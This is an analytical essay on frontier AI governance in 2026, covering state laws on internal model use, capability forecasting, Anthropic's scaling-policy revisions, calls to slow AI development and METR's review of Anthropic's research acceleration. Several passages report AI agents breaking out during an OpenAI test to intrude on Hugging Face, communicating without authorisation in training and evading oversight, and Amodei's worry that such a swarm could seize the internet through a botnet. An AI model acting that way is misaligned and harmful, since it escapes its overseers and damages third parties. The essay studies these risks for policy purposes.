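California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, was the only American state law of its kind in effect in July 2026. It requires the largest developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and how they review safeguards when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". This comes close to requiring a review before internal use, but the developer decides what the review involves, and limited use by a small team might not count as extensive. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has nearly identical wording.

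Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards, as Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Transformer. An Illinois law will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan.

Under SB 53, developers also report on the risks of using their models internally to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made these reports public, but legislators dropped that requirement after companies opposed it. One adviser reads the reports, and the state has no power to make a company act on them. If reports come three months apart, a six-week period of internal use has an even chance of falling entirely between two of them, in which case the state would learn of it only after the release.

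The policy researcher Mackenzie Arnold thought that OpenAI might not have had to report even the Hugging Face intrusion under any of the three state laws. The threshold for catastrophic risk is high. OpenAI's compliance document for SB 53 and the European code of practice gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage as examples of severe harm. It covers models OpenAI has released, and internal ones only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. July's incidents seem to fit that description, but an employee's misuse of an internal model does not.

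The European Union's AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce risks from the development and use of the most capable general-purpose models. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), the Act does not specify whether this requirement covers internal use, though the accompanying code of practice clarifies how companies can comply. Maheshwari and colleagues read the code as requiring companies to have plans for risks from internal use and to report on those risks, much as the state laws do.

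The Act also has a research exemption, and a company could argue that it covers tests like those OpenAI ran in July. As a matter of policy, the narrower reading, which would not exempt such tests, seems stronger. A duty to manage the risks of development would achieve little if most development counted as exempt research. The July tests also harmed a company that had no part in them. And a broad exemption would permanently exclude a model like Internal Model 1, which OpenAI never planned to put on the market.

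Maheshwari and colleagues propose a simpler rule than any of these laws. Whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it should argue in a risk report that the deployment is safe. The developer would have to write the report when it decides to use the model, rather than waiting for a quarterly date or a release. It would still decide what counts as substantially more capable, but it would at least have to make that judgement for each new model.

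### Whether earlier testing replaces the forecast

A developer that tests models only at release has to forecast the autonomy of untested models its staff are already using, and widen its buffer to allow for them. Testing before staff get access makes both the forecast and the extra margin unnecessary. In the earlier example, with a test every six months, three months to prepare safeguards and a four-month doubling time, the buffer was a factor of 4.8. Six weeks of untested internal use would raise it to 6.2. If the danger began at a time horizon of 40 hours, the early-warning threshold would have to fall from 8.4 hours to 6.5.

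The developer could go further and keep a dangerous model from its staff until the safeguards are ready. It would then need no forecast to make internal use safe, but if the safeguards took three months, staff would go that long without the company's best model. A developer that had foreseen the problem could have used the model straight away. Such delays matter to companies. When OpenAI withdrew its long-running model, one employee praised the company for doing so even though it slowed the company's own progress. A three-month wait would be much harder to accept, and a company that had not prepared would be under pressure to decide that weaker safeguards were good enough.

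Tests before access can also miss failures. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that the company's existing tests did not capture, and the company found out only because a limited group was using the model under monitoring. Widening access in stages is a sensible response, and it works best when the early failures are small and reversible, as most of these seem to have been.

The July intrusion shows most clearly why early testing may not be enough, because it happened during a test. OpenAI had to decide how strongly to isolate the agents before it had test results showing how much isolation they needed. Training has the same problem, since the first signs of unauthorised communication came from a training run in May. In both cases, the developer has to choose safeguards based on what it expects the model to be able to do. Model weights also need protection from theft as soon as they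 exist.

OpenAI's proposal for safety documentation before each reinforcement learning run would make this forecast explicit. The forecast would also be much easier to make than METR's six-month projection. If a run takes two months and time horizons double every four, the forecast has to allow for them to grow by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2.8 over six months. Staff can also test partly trained versions and stop the run if the model is improving faster than they expected.

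A shorter forecast also leaves less time for a trend break. The earlier count of one or two breaks in almost four years implies a chance of about 4% to 8% in any two months. If a third of breaks were large enough to carry a model past the dangerous level, they would add 1 to 3 percentage points to the chance of crossing it in two months, compared with 4 to 8 points over six months. With the costs used earlier, the developer could wait if trend breaks added less than about 7.5 points, so a two-month forecast would support waiting where a six-month forecast might not.

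That calculation assumes breaks are spread evenly over time, which is probably too generous. Reasoning models came with a new training method, so a two-month forecast that covers a very large run or an untried method is riskier than other forecasts of the same length. The developer knows which runs those are, so it could require stronger isolation for them from the start, however well the previous model did on its tests.

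METR also planned to keep forecasting even with access to internal models. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess whole companies by combining tests of their most advanced models with extrapolation. Testing earlier helps least with the safeguards that take longest to build. A test of an internal model might give a few weeks' or months' more notice than a test at release, which is far too little time to build protection against state-backed attackers if that takes years, as Karnofsky thought it could.

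## Choosing what a forecast should trigger

Some security measures take years to build, so a developer has to start them on the basis of a forecast. Most other responses can start much later. A developer can stop a training run, for example, on the day it decides to. A forecast of danger in 18 months is therefore a good reason to hire security staff now, but not a good reason to halt training yet, even if the developer fully believes it.

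### From extra tests to a paused training run

The table lists responses from mildest to strongest. It uses published lead times where they exist, but the entries on cost and evidence are rough judgements.

| Response | Time to put in place | Cost if the forecast is wrong | Reversible? | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent tests | One to two weeks for METR's time horizon | Staff time that could have gone into better tests | Yes | A plausible chance of crossing a threshold before the next scheduled test |
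| Outside review | 30 days under Anthropic's policy | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets | Mostly | A verdict that rests more on judgement than on tests |
| Stronger security and monitoring | Weeks for some monitoring, years for protection against states | Slower work and extra computation | Yes | A small chance of danger within the time the work takes |
| Limits on internal use | Almost none | Slower research | Yes | An early-warning result, or a new model far ahead of the last |
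| Staged release | Almost none | Some lost sales | Yes | Test results that leave real doubt |
| Withheld release | None | Lost sales, and users lose the model's help | Yes, but not the lost months | Evidence about the model itself |
| Slower or paused training | Almost none | Idle computers and lost ground to rivals | Yes, but not the lost months | A strong forecast that the next model will arrive before its safeguards |

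Most of the responses that take longest to prepare are cheap, so a developer can start on them with only a weak forecast. It can wait for test results before doing anything drastic, because the expensive responses are quick to carry out. Training is the main exception, since the model could be stolen before the results arrive.

With the costs used earlier, security work becomes worthwhile when the forecast chance reaches about 1%, and withholding a product when it reaches 10%. If pausing training cost three times as much as withholding a product, it would become worthwhile at 25%. That threshold would rise to 40% if the pause prevented only half the harm because rivals kept making progress.

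A company can pause quickly only if it has prepared to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped the procedures for keeping the company able to pause, and worries that Anthropic now won't even consider pausing. Preparing takes little effort. A developer can decide in advance who may stop a run and what the idle staff and computers would do, and it could reasonably do this even if it thinks the forecast is probably wrong.

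Lead times matter most for security. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. According to Mowshowitz, the first one set targets of January 2027, then about 10 months away, for world-class internal red-teaming (staff attacking the company's own safeguards) and July 2027, about 16 months away, for a broad security upgrade. Anthropic also thought that automated research could arrive as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. If automated research did arrive that early, the security upgrade would be several months late. Outsiders can see this gap only because Anthropic published both the forecast and the target dates.

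Staged release and limits on internal use also produce evidence, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express reports that OpenAI later gave Astra to a limited set of users first. A pause in training gives staff time to study existing models, but they may learn little about what the next run will produce.

### Anthropic's change of commitments

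Until 2026, Anthropic tied some of the strongest responses to its own capability thresholds, whatever its competitors did. It hoped this would force its staff to build safeguards and encourage other companies to adopt similar policies, and both happened to some extent. It also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but this mostly failed. The thresholds were so ambiguous that Anthropic could rarely show that a model had definitely crossed one, and the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

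Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old commitments with three things. The first is what the company plans to do regardless of anyone else, including the Roadmap's targets, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments and promises to grade itself on. The second is a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. The third is a short list of promises that depend on competitors:

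- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its research-automation threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety, and delay if it has to.
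- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic justifies this as a response to a collective-action problem. The public faces the combined risk from all developers. If one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

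The argument depends on whether a pause would add more risk than it removes, which Anthropic doesn't try to quantify. Suppose a careful developer's models carry a 2% chance of catastrophe and a careless rival's carry 6%, for a total of about 8%. A pause by the careful developer removes its 2%, so the world is safer unless the pause pushes the rival's risk above 8%. A pause of several years might do that, since the rival would gain customers, staff and influence over the rules, but a pause of six weeks probably wouldn't. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger against the long pauses its old policy might have required than against short ones.

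The first promise also contains a forecast about rivals. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, so any real doubt about competitors releases it from the promise. Mowshowitz points out that the list omits the case he considers most likely, a strong competitor with weaker safety measures. Anthropic partly answered this in April 2026 by adding that it might pause in other cases too, and in the July version it says it will "strongly consider" doing so. Nobody could show that Anthropic had broken this statement of intent.

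Mowshowitz objects more broadly that a company was never bound by a threshold if it moves the threshold when its models get close. Anthropic can change its policy at any time, and it decides for itself whether its argument for safety is strong. He thinks a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough, and he finds nothing in the policy that would stop it from releasing the model. The record gives him some support, since Anthropic dropped its junior-researcher threshold just as it was becoming hard to show that its models were below that threshold.

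In its defence, Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Retreating openly is certainly better than hiding the retreat. Karnofsky, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), had also argued that companies should treat early safety frameworks like first versions of a product, releasing them and then continuing to improve them. He suggested that critics look less at the frameworks' lack of rigour and more at how often companies revise them and whether they settle the open questions they list.

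By that standard, some of the later revisions look good. In April, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But Karnofsky's approach works better for a rule that nobody yet knows how to write than for one that has become burdensome, because a company has a reason to call any retreat from a burdensome rule an improvement. The critics seem right that Anthropic's own thresholds no longer bind it, so binding limits would have to come from laws or from agreements with other companies.

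### Amodei's call to slow down

In a July 2026 letter, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta called for the US government to have tools to slow AI development if necessary, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter.

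On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had been about as misaligned as they would need to be to cause a catastrophe, and had lacked only the ability to cause one. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

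Both reasons concern models that did not yet exist, so the argument rests on a forecast. The forecast is usefully specific about timing, between March and September 2027. But Amodei expressed it as a worry rather than a probability, so it is hard to weigh against the downsides of slowing down.

Amodei thought that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Current models show both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

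1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this alone, and Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that it would include desks, badges and company laptops.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government waivers from antitrust law where they need them.
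3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei would meanwhile keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised evaluators the same access, but did not think companies needed to wait for an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk also agreed. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but wanted to work through the details. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported outside evaluators and deliberate pacing, but said a handful of companies must not control AI.

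Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that President Trump rejected any significant slowdown because of competition with China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. His example, in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, is that Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, asked why Anthropic and OpenAI needed the government's help to slow down when nothing stopped them from doing so themselves.

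Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium.

### What companies have done since

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside evaluator to check it again, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Its four layers concern the quality of safeguards rather than the speed of progress, so it covers the lower half of the ladder at most.

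Anthropic agreed in October to have METR assess its models and safety practices. In December, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise of employee-like access was excellent but that companies had not fully delivered it, because they still had intellectual property to protect. This matters especially for forecasts, because a company's plans for its next model are both the most useful evidence and what it most wants to keep secret.

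On November 30 Anthropic announced stronger measures. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

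This seems to be the clearest case so far of a developer slowing its training because of where the trend was heading. OpenAI's slowdown in August, by contrast, followed an incident and alarming test results. The six-week delay set Anthropic back only modestly, since a time horizon that doubles every four months grows by about 30% in six weeks. The delay was also useful whether or not the forecast was right, because it freed staff who helped find and fix over 18,000 internal security issues. However, Amodei presented these voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

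Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommended that a law require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Even if each wait delayed the next model by the full 14 days, six waits would add only 84 days.

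The real delay would be shorter still, because staff can keep using the previous model during the wait. Suppose research runs at 1.8 times its unaided speed with the old model and 2.2 times with the new one. A 14-day wait then postpones the next model by about two and a half days, and a 90-day wait by about 16. If the new model instead raised the speed from 2 times to 10 times, the 14-day wait would postpone the next model by about 11 days. The rule therefore causes the longest delay when a model is a very large improvement, which is when a company would most want time to examine it. The rule also needs no forecast to trigger it, and the wait ends automatically.

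### The proposals in Congress

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also set out five principles for a law. By then, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The table covers these proposals, Amodei's principles and a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes.

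| Proposal | What distinguishes it | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | The model |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan), revised | No binding federal safety standards | The model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | The model and the trend |
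| Amodei's principles | Risk assessment when training or internal use begins, a waiting period, and a block on models whose capabilities outrun their safety | The model, before and after training |
| Casar–Sanders bill | A permanent ban on superintelligent AI | A level of capability |

The MONITOR Act is closest to a verdict on the current model, with the government deciding. Its approval step would not have covered OpenAI's Internal Model 1, which the company never meant to release, though the power to block dangerous models might apply more broadly.

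The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three congressional proposals that directly addresses a trend. Unlike a capability threshold, a limit on growth can be set without knowing where the danger begins. But it needs a measure of growth that companies can't easily game. A capability index is a poor measure because its slope depends so much on the break date and on which internal models count. Evaluators inside the companies would help, since they could at least see those models.

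Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take effect only 18 months after it passed. Over those 18 months, time horizons would grow about sixfold if they doubled every seven months and about 23-fold if they doubled every four. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027, most of it would take effect in the summer of 2028, more than a year after the earliest date in Amodei's warning.

Amodei's principles and the Casar–Sanders ban both appear to depend on a model's level of capability, but a regulator would need a forecast to apply them in time. To block a training run, the regulator would have to predict what it will produce. A ban on superintelligence also needs a forecast, because by the time a test detects a superintelligent model, someone has already broken the law. According to Diario TI, Amodei would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and proposes no values for them.

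### False alarms, rivals and self-interest

A false alarm does the most damage when it leads to a pause, because leaving computers idle does little good if the danger doesn't come. A developer should therefore give any pause an end date and extend it only if there is fresh evidence. A law is harder to reverse than a pause. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in February 2026, accepted that automated research would at least bring a sharp acceleration, but still opposed binding standards at that point, mainly because of doubts that policymakers could design them well. A law that required companies to publish forecasts and give evaluators access would largely avoid this objection, because it would leave the hard technical choices until there was more evidence.

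The risk of losing ground to less careful rivals is a serious objection to pauses, but hardly one to tests, outside review or most security work. How serious it is depends on the length of the pause. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks while its rivals improved at the rate Anthropic had before its acceleration, it would need less than seven more weeks at 1.9 times that rate to recover its lead. Rivals may well be improving faster than that, and the objection is stronger for a pause of a year or two. Amodei's answer for longer slowdowns is coordination at home and chip controls abroad. China called the slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to a headline in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

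The investor Michael Burry made the most direct accusation of self-interest, arguing that slowing down protects the leading companies from competition and that talk of danger is useful hype before a public share offering. Anthropic went public in November, so the motive is plausible. Huang and Isaac, in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, quote Sacks telling the companies to stop pretending that their reasons were purely altruistic.

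But a forecaster with something to gain may still be right, and people with less to gain made similar or stronger predictions. METR found the acceleration in Anthropic's models after Amodei had warned of it. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton gave up jobs at Anthropic and issued harsher warnings than his. Companies also have a large interest in predicting the opposite, that the next model will be safe enough to sell, and critics of the slowdown mention this much less often.

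It is probably more useful to ask who would bear the burden of each response. When Anthropic delayed its own training, the burden fell on Anthropic. An antitrust waiver could benefit the companies that ask for it, so outsiders should want to see what those companies agree to under it. The burden of a growth limit would depend on its design. If the law capped how fast each company could improve on its own past models, a company a year behind could never catch up, and Burry would have a point. If it capped only how fast anyone could move beyond the best existing model, most of the burden would fall on the leader.

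## A full example: Anthropic's research-automation verdict in 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress. In November it declared that it had crossed its own threshold for research automation. METR spent most of the time in between analyzing the company's internal data, so outsiders know more about this verdict than about any other of its kind, though they still can't see most of the evidence.

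### What counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's policy of July 8, version 3.4, has two research-automation conditions. The first is that models could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers, and the second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Nobody in this dispute thought models met the first condition yet, so they disagreed only about the second.

Dramatic acceleration requires two things. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best stretch of at least three model generations it has seen without such help. Second, it must be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research rather than more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

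In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a ninefold one. If computing power only triples, as it does in an ordinary year, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. That is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so algorithmic research has to go three times as fast.

Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less. If the weight of labour is 0.55, Redwood's best guess, it would make algorithmic research about 1.5 times as fast and overall progress in Anthropic's example about 1.2 times as fast. Staff would have to be about 7.4 times as productive to double overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates, by a different method, that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

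This gap explains why figures about coding don't settle the verdict. In July, Kwa (2026) argued that if Anthropic's new code was as good and as concise as the old, the eightfold rise in code implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, Anthropic would have a little more than doubled its output but fallen well short of doubling its progress.

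The words "or expect" bring a forecast into the threshold, so Anthropic can cross it before the doubling happens. If the definition said only "observe", the threshold would lag behind events, as OpenAI's speed criterion does. But the definition gives no probability or date. It could mean that a doubling is more likely than not with the next model, or that one is likely within two years. On the second reading, Anthropic had arguably crossed the threshold as soon as the policy took effect.

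### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, covering its models as of mid-July, and rated the risk from automated research as low. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its speed. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic was less confident in the low rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

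METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

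METR seems right about this. The public statement was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With that much error, a central estimate of 1.97 means nearly even odds that progress had already doubled. Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high, which would lower those odds, perhaps to one in three, but that is still too likely to be described as "not yet". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

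Anthropic could have avoided the problem by publishing its probability of having crossed the threshold along with its verdict. It would then also have had to address the word "expect". An indicator at 1.97 has to rise only 1.5% to reach 2, and Anthropic had more models on the way. To deny that it expected a doubling, the company would have needed a reason to think the acceleration was about to fade.

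### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR published two documents on November 5. One reviewed the August report's section on automated research, as METR had done in May for the February report. The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, reported on a new investigation by METR's staff, from August 12 to October 29, into whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

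METR received far more information than an outside evaluator normally does. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, this included benchmark scores for internal models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training computation, headcount, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with important staff. Anthropic ruled out some particularly sensitive interview topics and refused a small number of requests for data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa points out, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

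The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR dated models from the day most employees could use them, which let it put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR added the newer internal models and got 1.9 times.

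| Question | METR's answer | How sure METR was |
|---|---|---|
| How fast has Anthropic's capability index grown since October 2025? | 1.9 times the earlier rate | 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| How fast are capabilities on well-specified tasks improving overall? | About twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | About 80% | Very uncertain |
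| Did training computation start growing faster? | No, so it can't explain the speed-up | Confident |
| Will a bottleneck stop the acceleration within 12 months? | No evidence of a significant one | Not confident |

The 1.9 figure is a measurement, and its interval covers statistical error. The range from 1.3 to 3 is METR's judgement after seeing all the evidence, including doubts about whether the index tracks what matters. Most of the METR staff on the project thought progress had roughly doubled, but there was considerable disagreement among them.

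Anthropic used more computing power for training every year, but the rate of increase had not gone up, which rules out the simplest explanation for a speed-up. In the company's example, where computation and algorithms contribute equally, everything other than computation would have to improve about 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

METR credited most of this to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the figure of about 80% and METR's warning that it is very uncertain. Some of the public evidence is about timing. Luisa Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the speed-up seems to begin around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code alone for hours. METR also thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025, which weakens this evidence. The case for AI as the main cause is stronger for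 the months since then.

Anthropic's own records are consistent with this. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's measured AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Anthropic had not found Claude to be fully autonomous in any area it measured. Staff also told METR that AI contributed mostly by assisting them, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

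Staff gave much more extreme estimates in informal Slack polls. Users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Even if the polls were accurate, a 12-fold productivity gain would make progress only about 2.5 times as fast under Redwood's formula in Anthropic's example.

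METR didn't find that shortages of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas were likely to halt the acceleration within a year. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, so this finding falls short of a forecast that nothing will slow Anthropic's researchers down. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks from the public version.

That was one of many redactions. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

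### Had progress really doubled?

In Rodriguez's view, the philosopher Toby Ord made the strongest objection to the public figures. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Separating out that jump leaves a trend only about 1.4 times as steep as before. The distinction matters a lot for a forecast because a steeper trend will continue by itself, while a jump won't repeat unless Anthropic makes another unusually large run. Buck Shlegeris replied that the index was just the main part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had let it publish, not the main reason for METR's conclusion.

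METR repeated its calculation with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and nearly every version gave a figure close to 2. These checks make a simple error in the analysis unlikely, but they don't rule out Ord's explanation, because Ord accepts the scores and disputes what they mean. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but outsiders can't weigh that evidence against Ord's explanation.

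Comparing Anthropic's recent progress with its own past may also overstate the speed-up. Its earlier progress could have been unusually slow, and the speed-up looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with those of other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but came away convinced.

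The index also consists of tasks that are easy to grade. Messier work may have sped up less, in which case METR's figure is too high. But the index can also miss real gains. Scores on mathematics tests have not risen much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve some of the field's most famous open problems.

Even if METR's estimate is exactly right, Anthropic may not have crossed its threshold. On one natural reading, the policy compares actual progress with what Anthropic would have achieved without significant help from AI. If progress rose to 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, other causes added the remaining fifth of 0.9, or 0.18. Progress without AI would then have been 1.18 times the old rate, and AI would have multiplied it by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6.

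| Overall pace, compared with the old rate | Pace without AI, if AI caused 80% of the increase | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.8 | 1.36 | 2.1 |

On this reading, Anthropic would need an overall pace of about 2.7 times the old rate, which is within METR's range but near the top. Under a looser reading, one compares progress only with the past and then judges whether AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the change. Based on the assessment and the policy's wording, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold.

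The pace may also have changed during the year. METR's 1.9 is an average since October 2025. If the pace had risen steadily from the old rate over those 12 months, it would have reached about 2.8 by the end. The jump with Mythos makes a steady rise unlikely, but METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased again. Anyone who takes those signs seriously can reasonably say that Anthropic should have expected a doubling, whether or not it had observed one.

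### Low risk and a crossed threshold

In its private report, Anthropic in effect concluded that the July models posed a low risk and had plausibly crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold concerns how fast capabilities are growing, and a company can improve its models very quickly while they are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. In this respect, the acceleration condition works as an early-warning threshold, although Anthropic lists it as a capability threshold.

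Supporters of verdicts on current models can reasonably call this case a success. The low rating concerned the models Anthropic had, and METR found even in October that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. Those models would have had the same abilities whether the indicator stood at 1.97 or 2.03. Anthropic could also test Models 3 and 4 when they arrived.

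Supporters of a forecast-based rule can point to the same facts. If progress is accelerating, a developer should expect to see a low rating like July's some months before a high one. The threshold also depends on what Anthropic expects. If the company waited until it was sure of the doubling, it would lose time that the threshold was meant to provide.

The amount of time depends on whether the acceleration continues. If the pace stays at twice the old one, eight years' worth of past progress will take four years. Rodriguez describes a faster case, in which the time needed for two years' worth falls from a year to six months, then three months, then six weeks. The same eight years' worth would then take less than two years, and the last four years' worth would take only four and a half months. METR could not rule out a large further speed-up within six months.

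A crossing is still not dangerous in itself. Under the decision rule used earlier, a one-in-three chance of reaching a dangerous level would justify withholding a product and probably pausing training. A one-in-three chance that progress has doubled justifies much less, because the harm would come later, if at all. To decide whether to pause, Anthropic would also need to estimate how far its models were from causing serious harm and how long its safeguards would take to put in place.

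### What Anthropic did about it

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to measure. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He promised a report in the coming weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy, along with new steps on safety and security.

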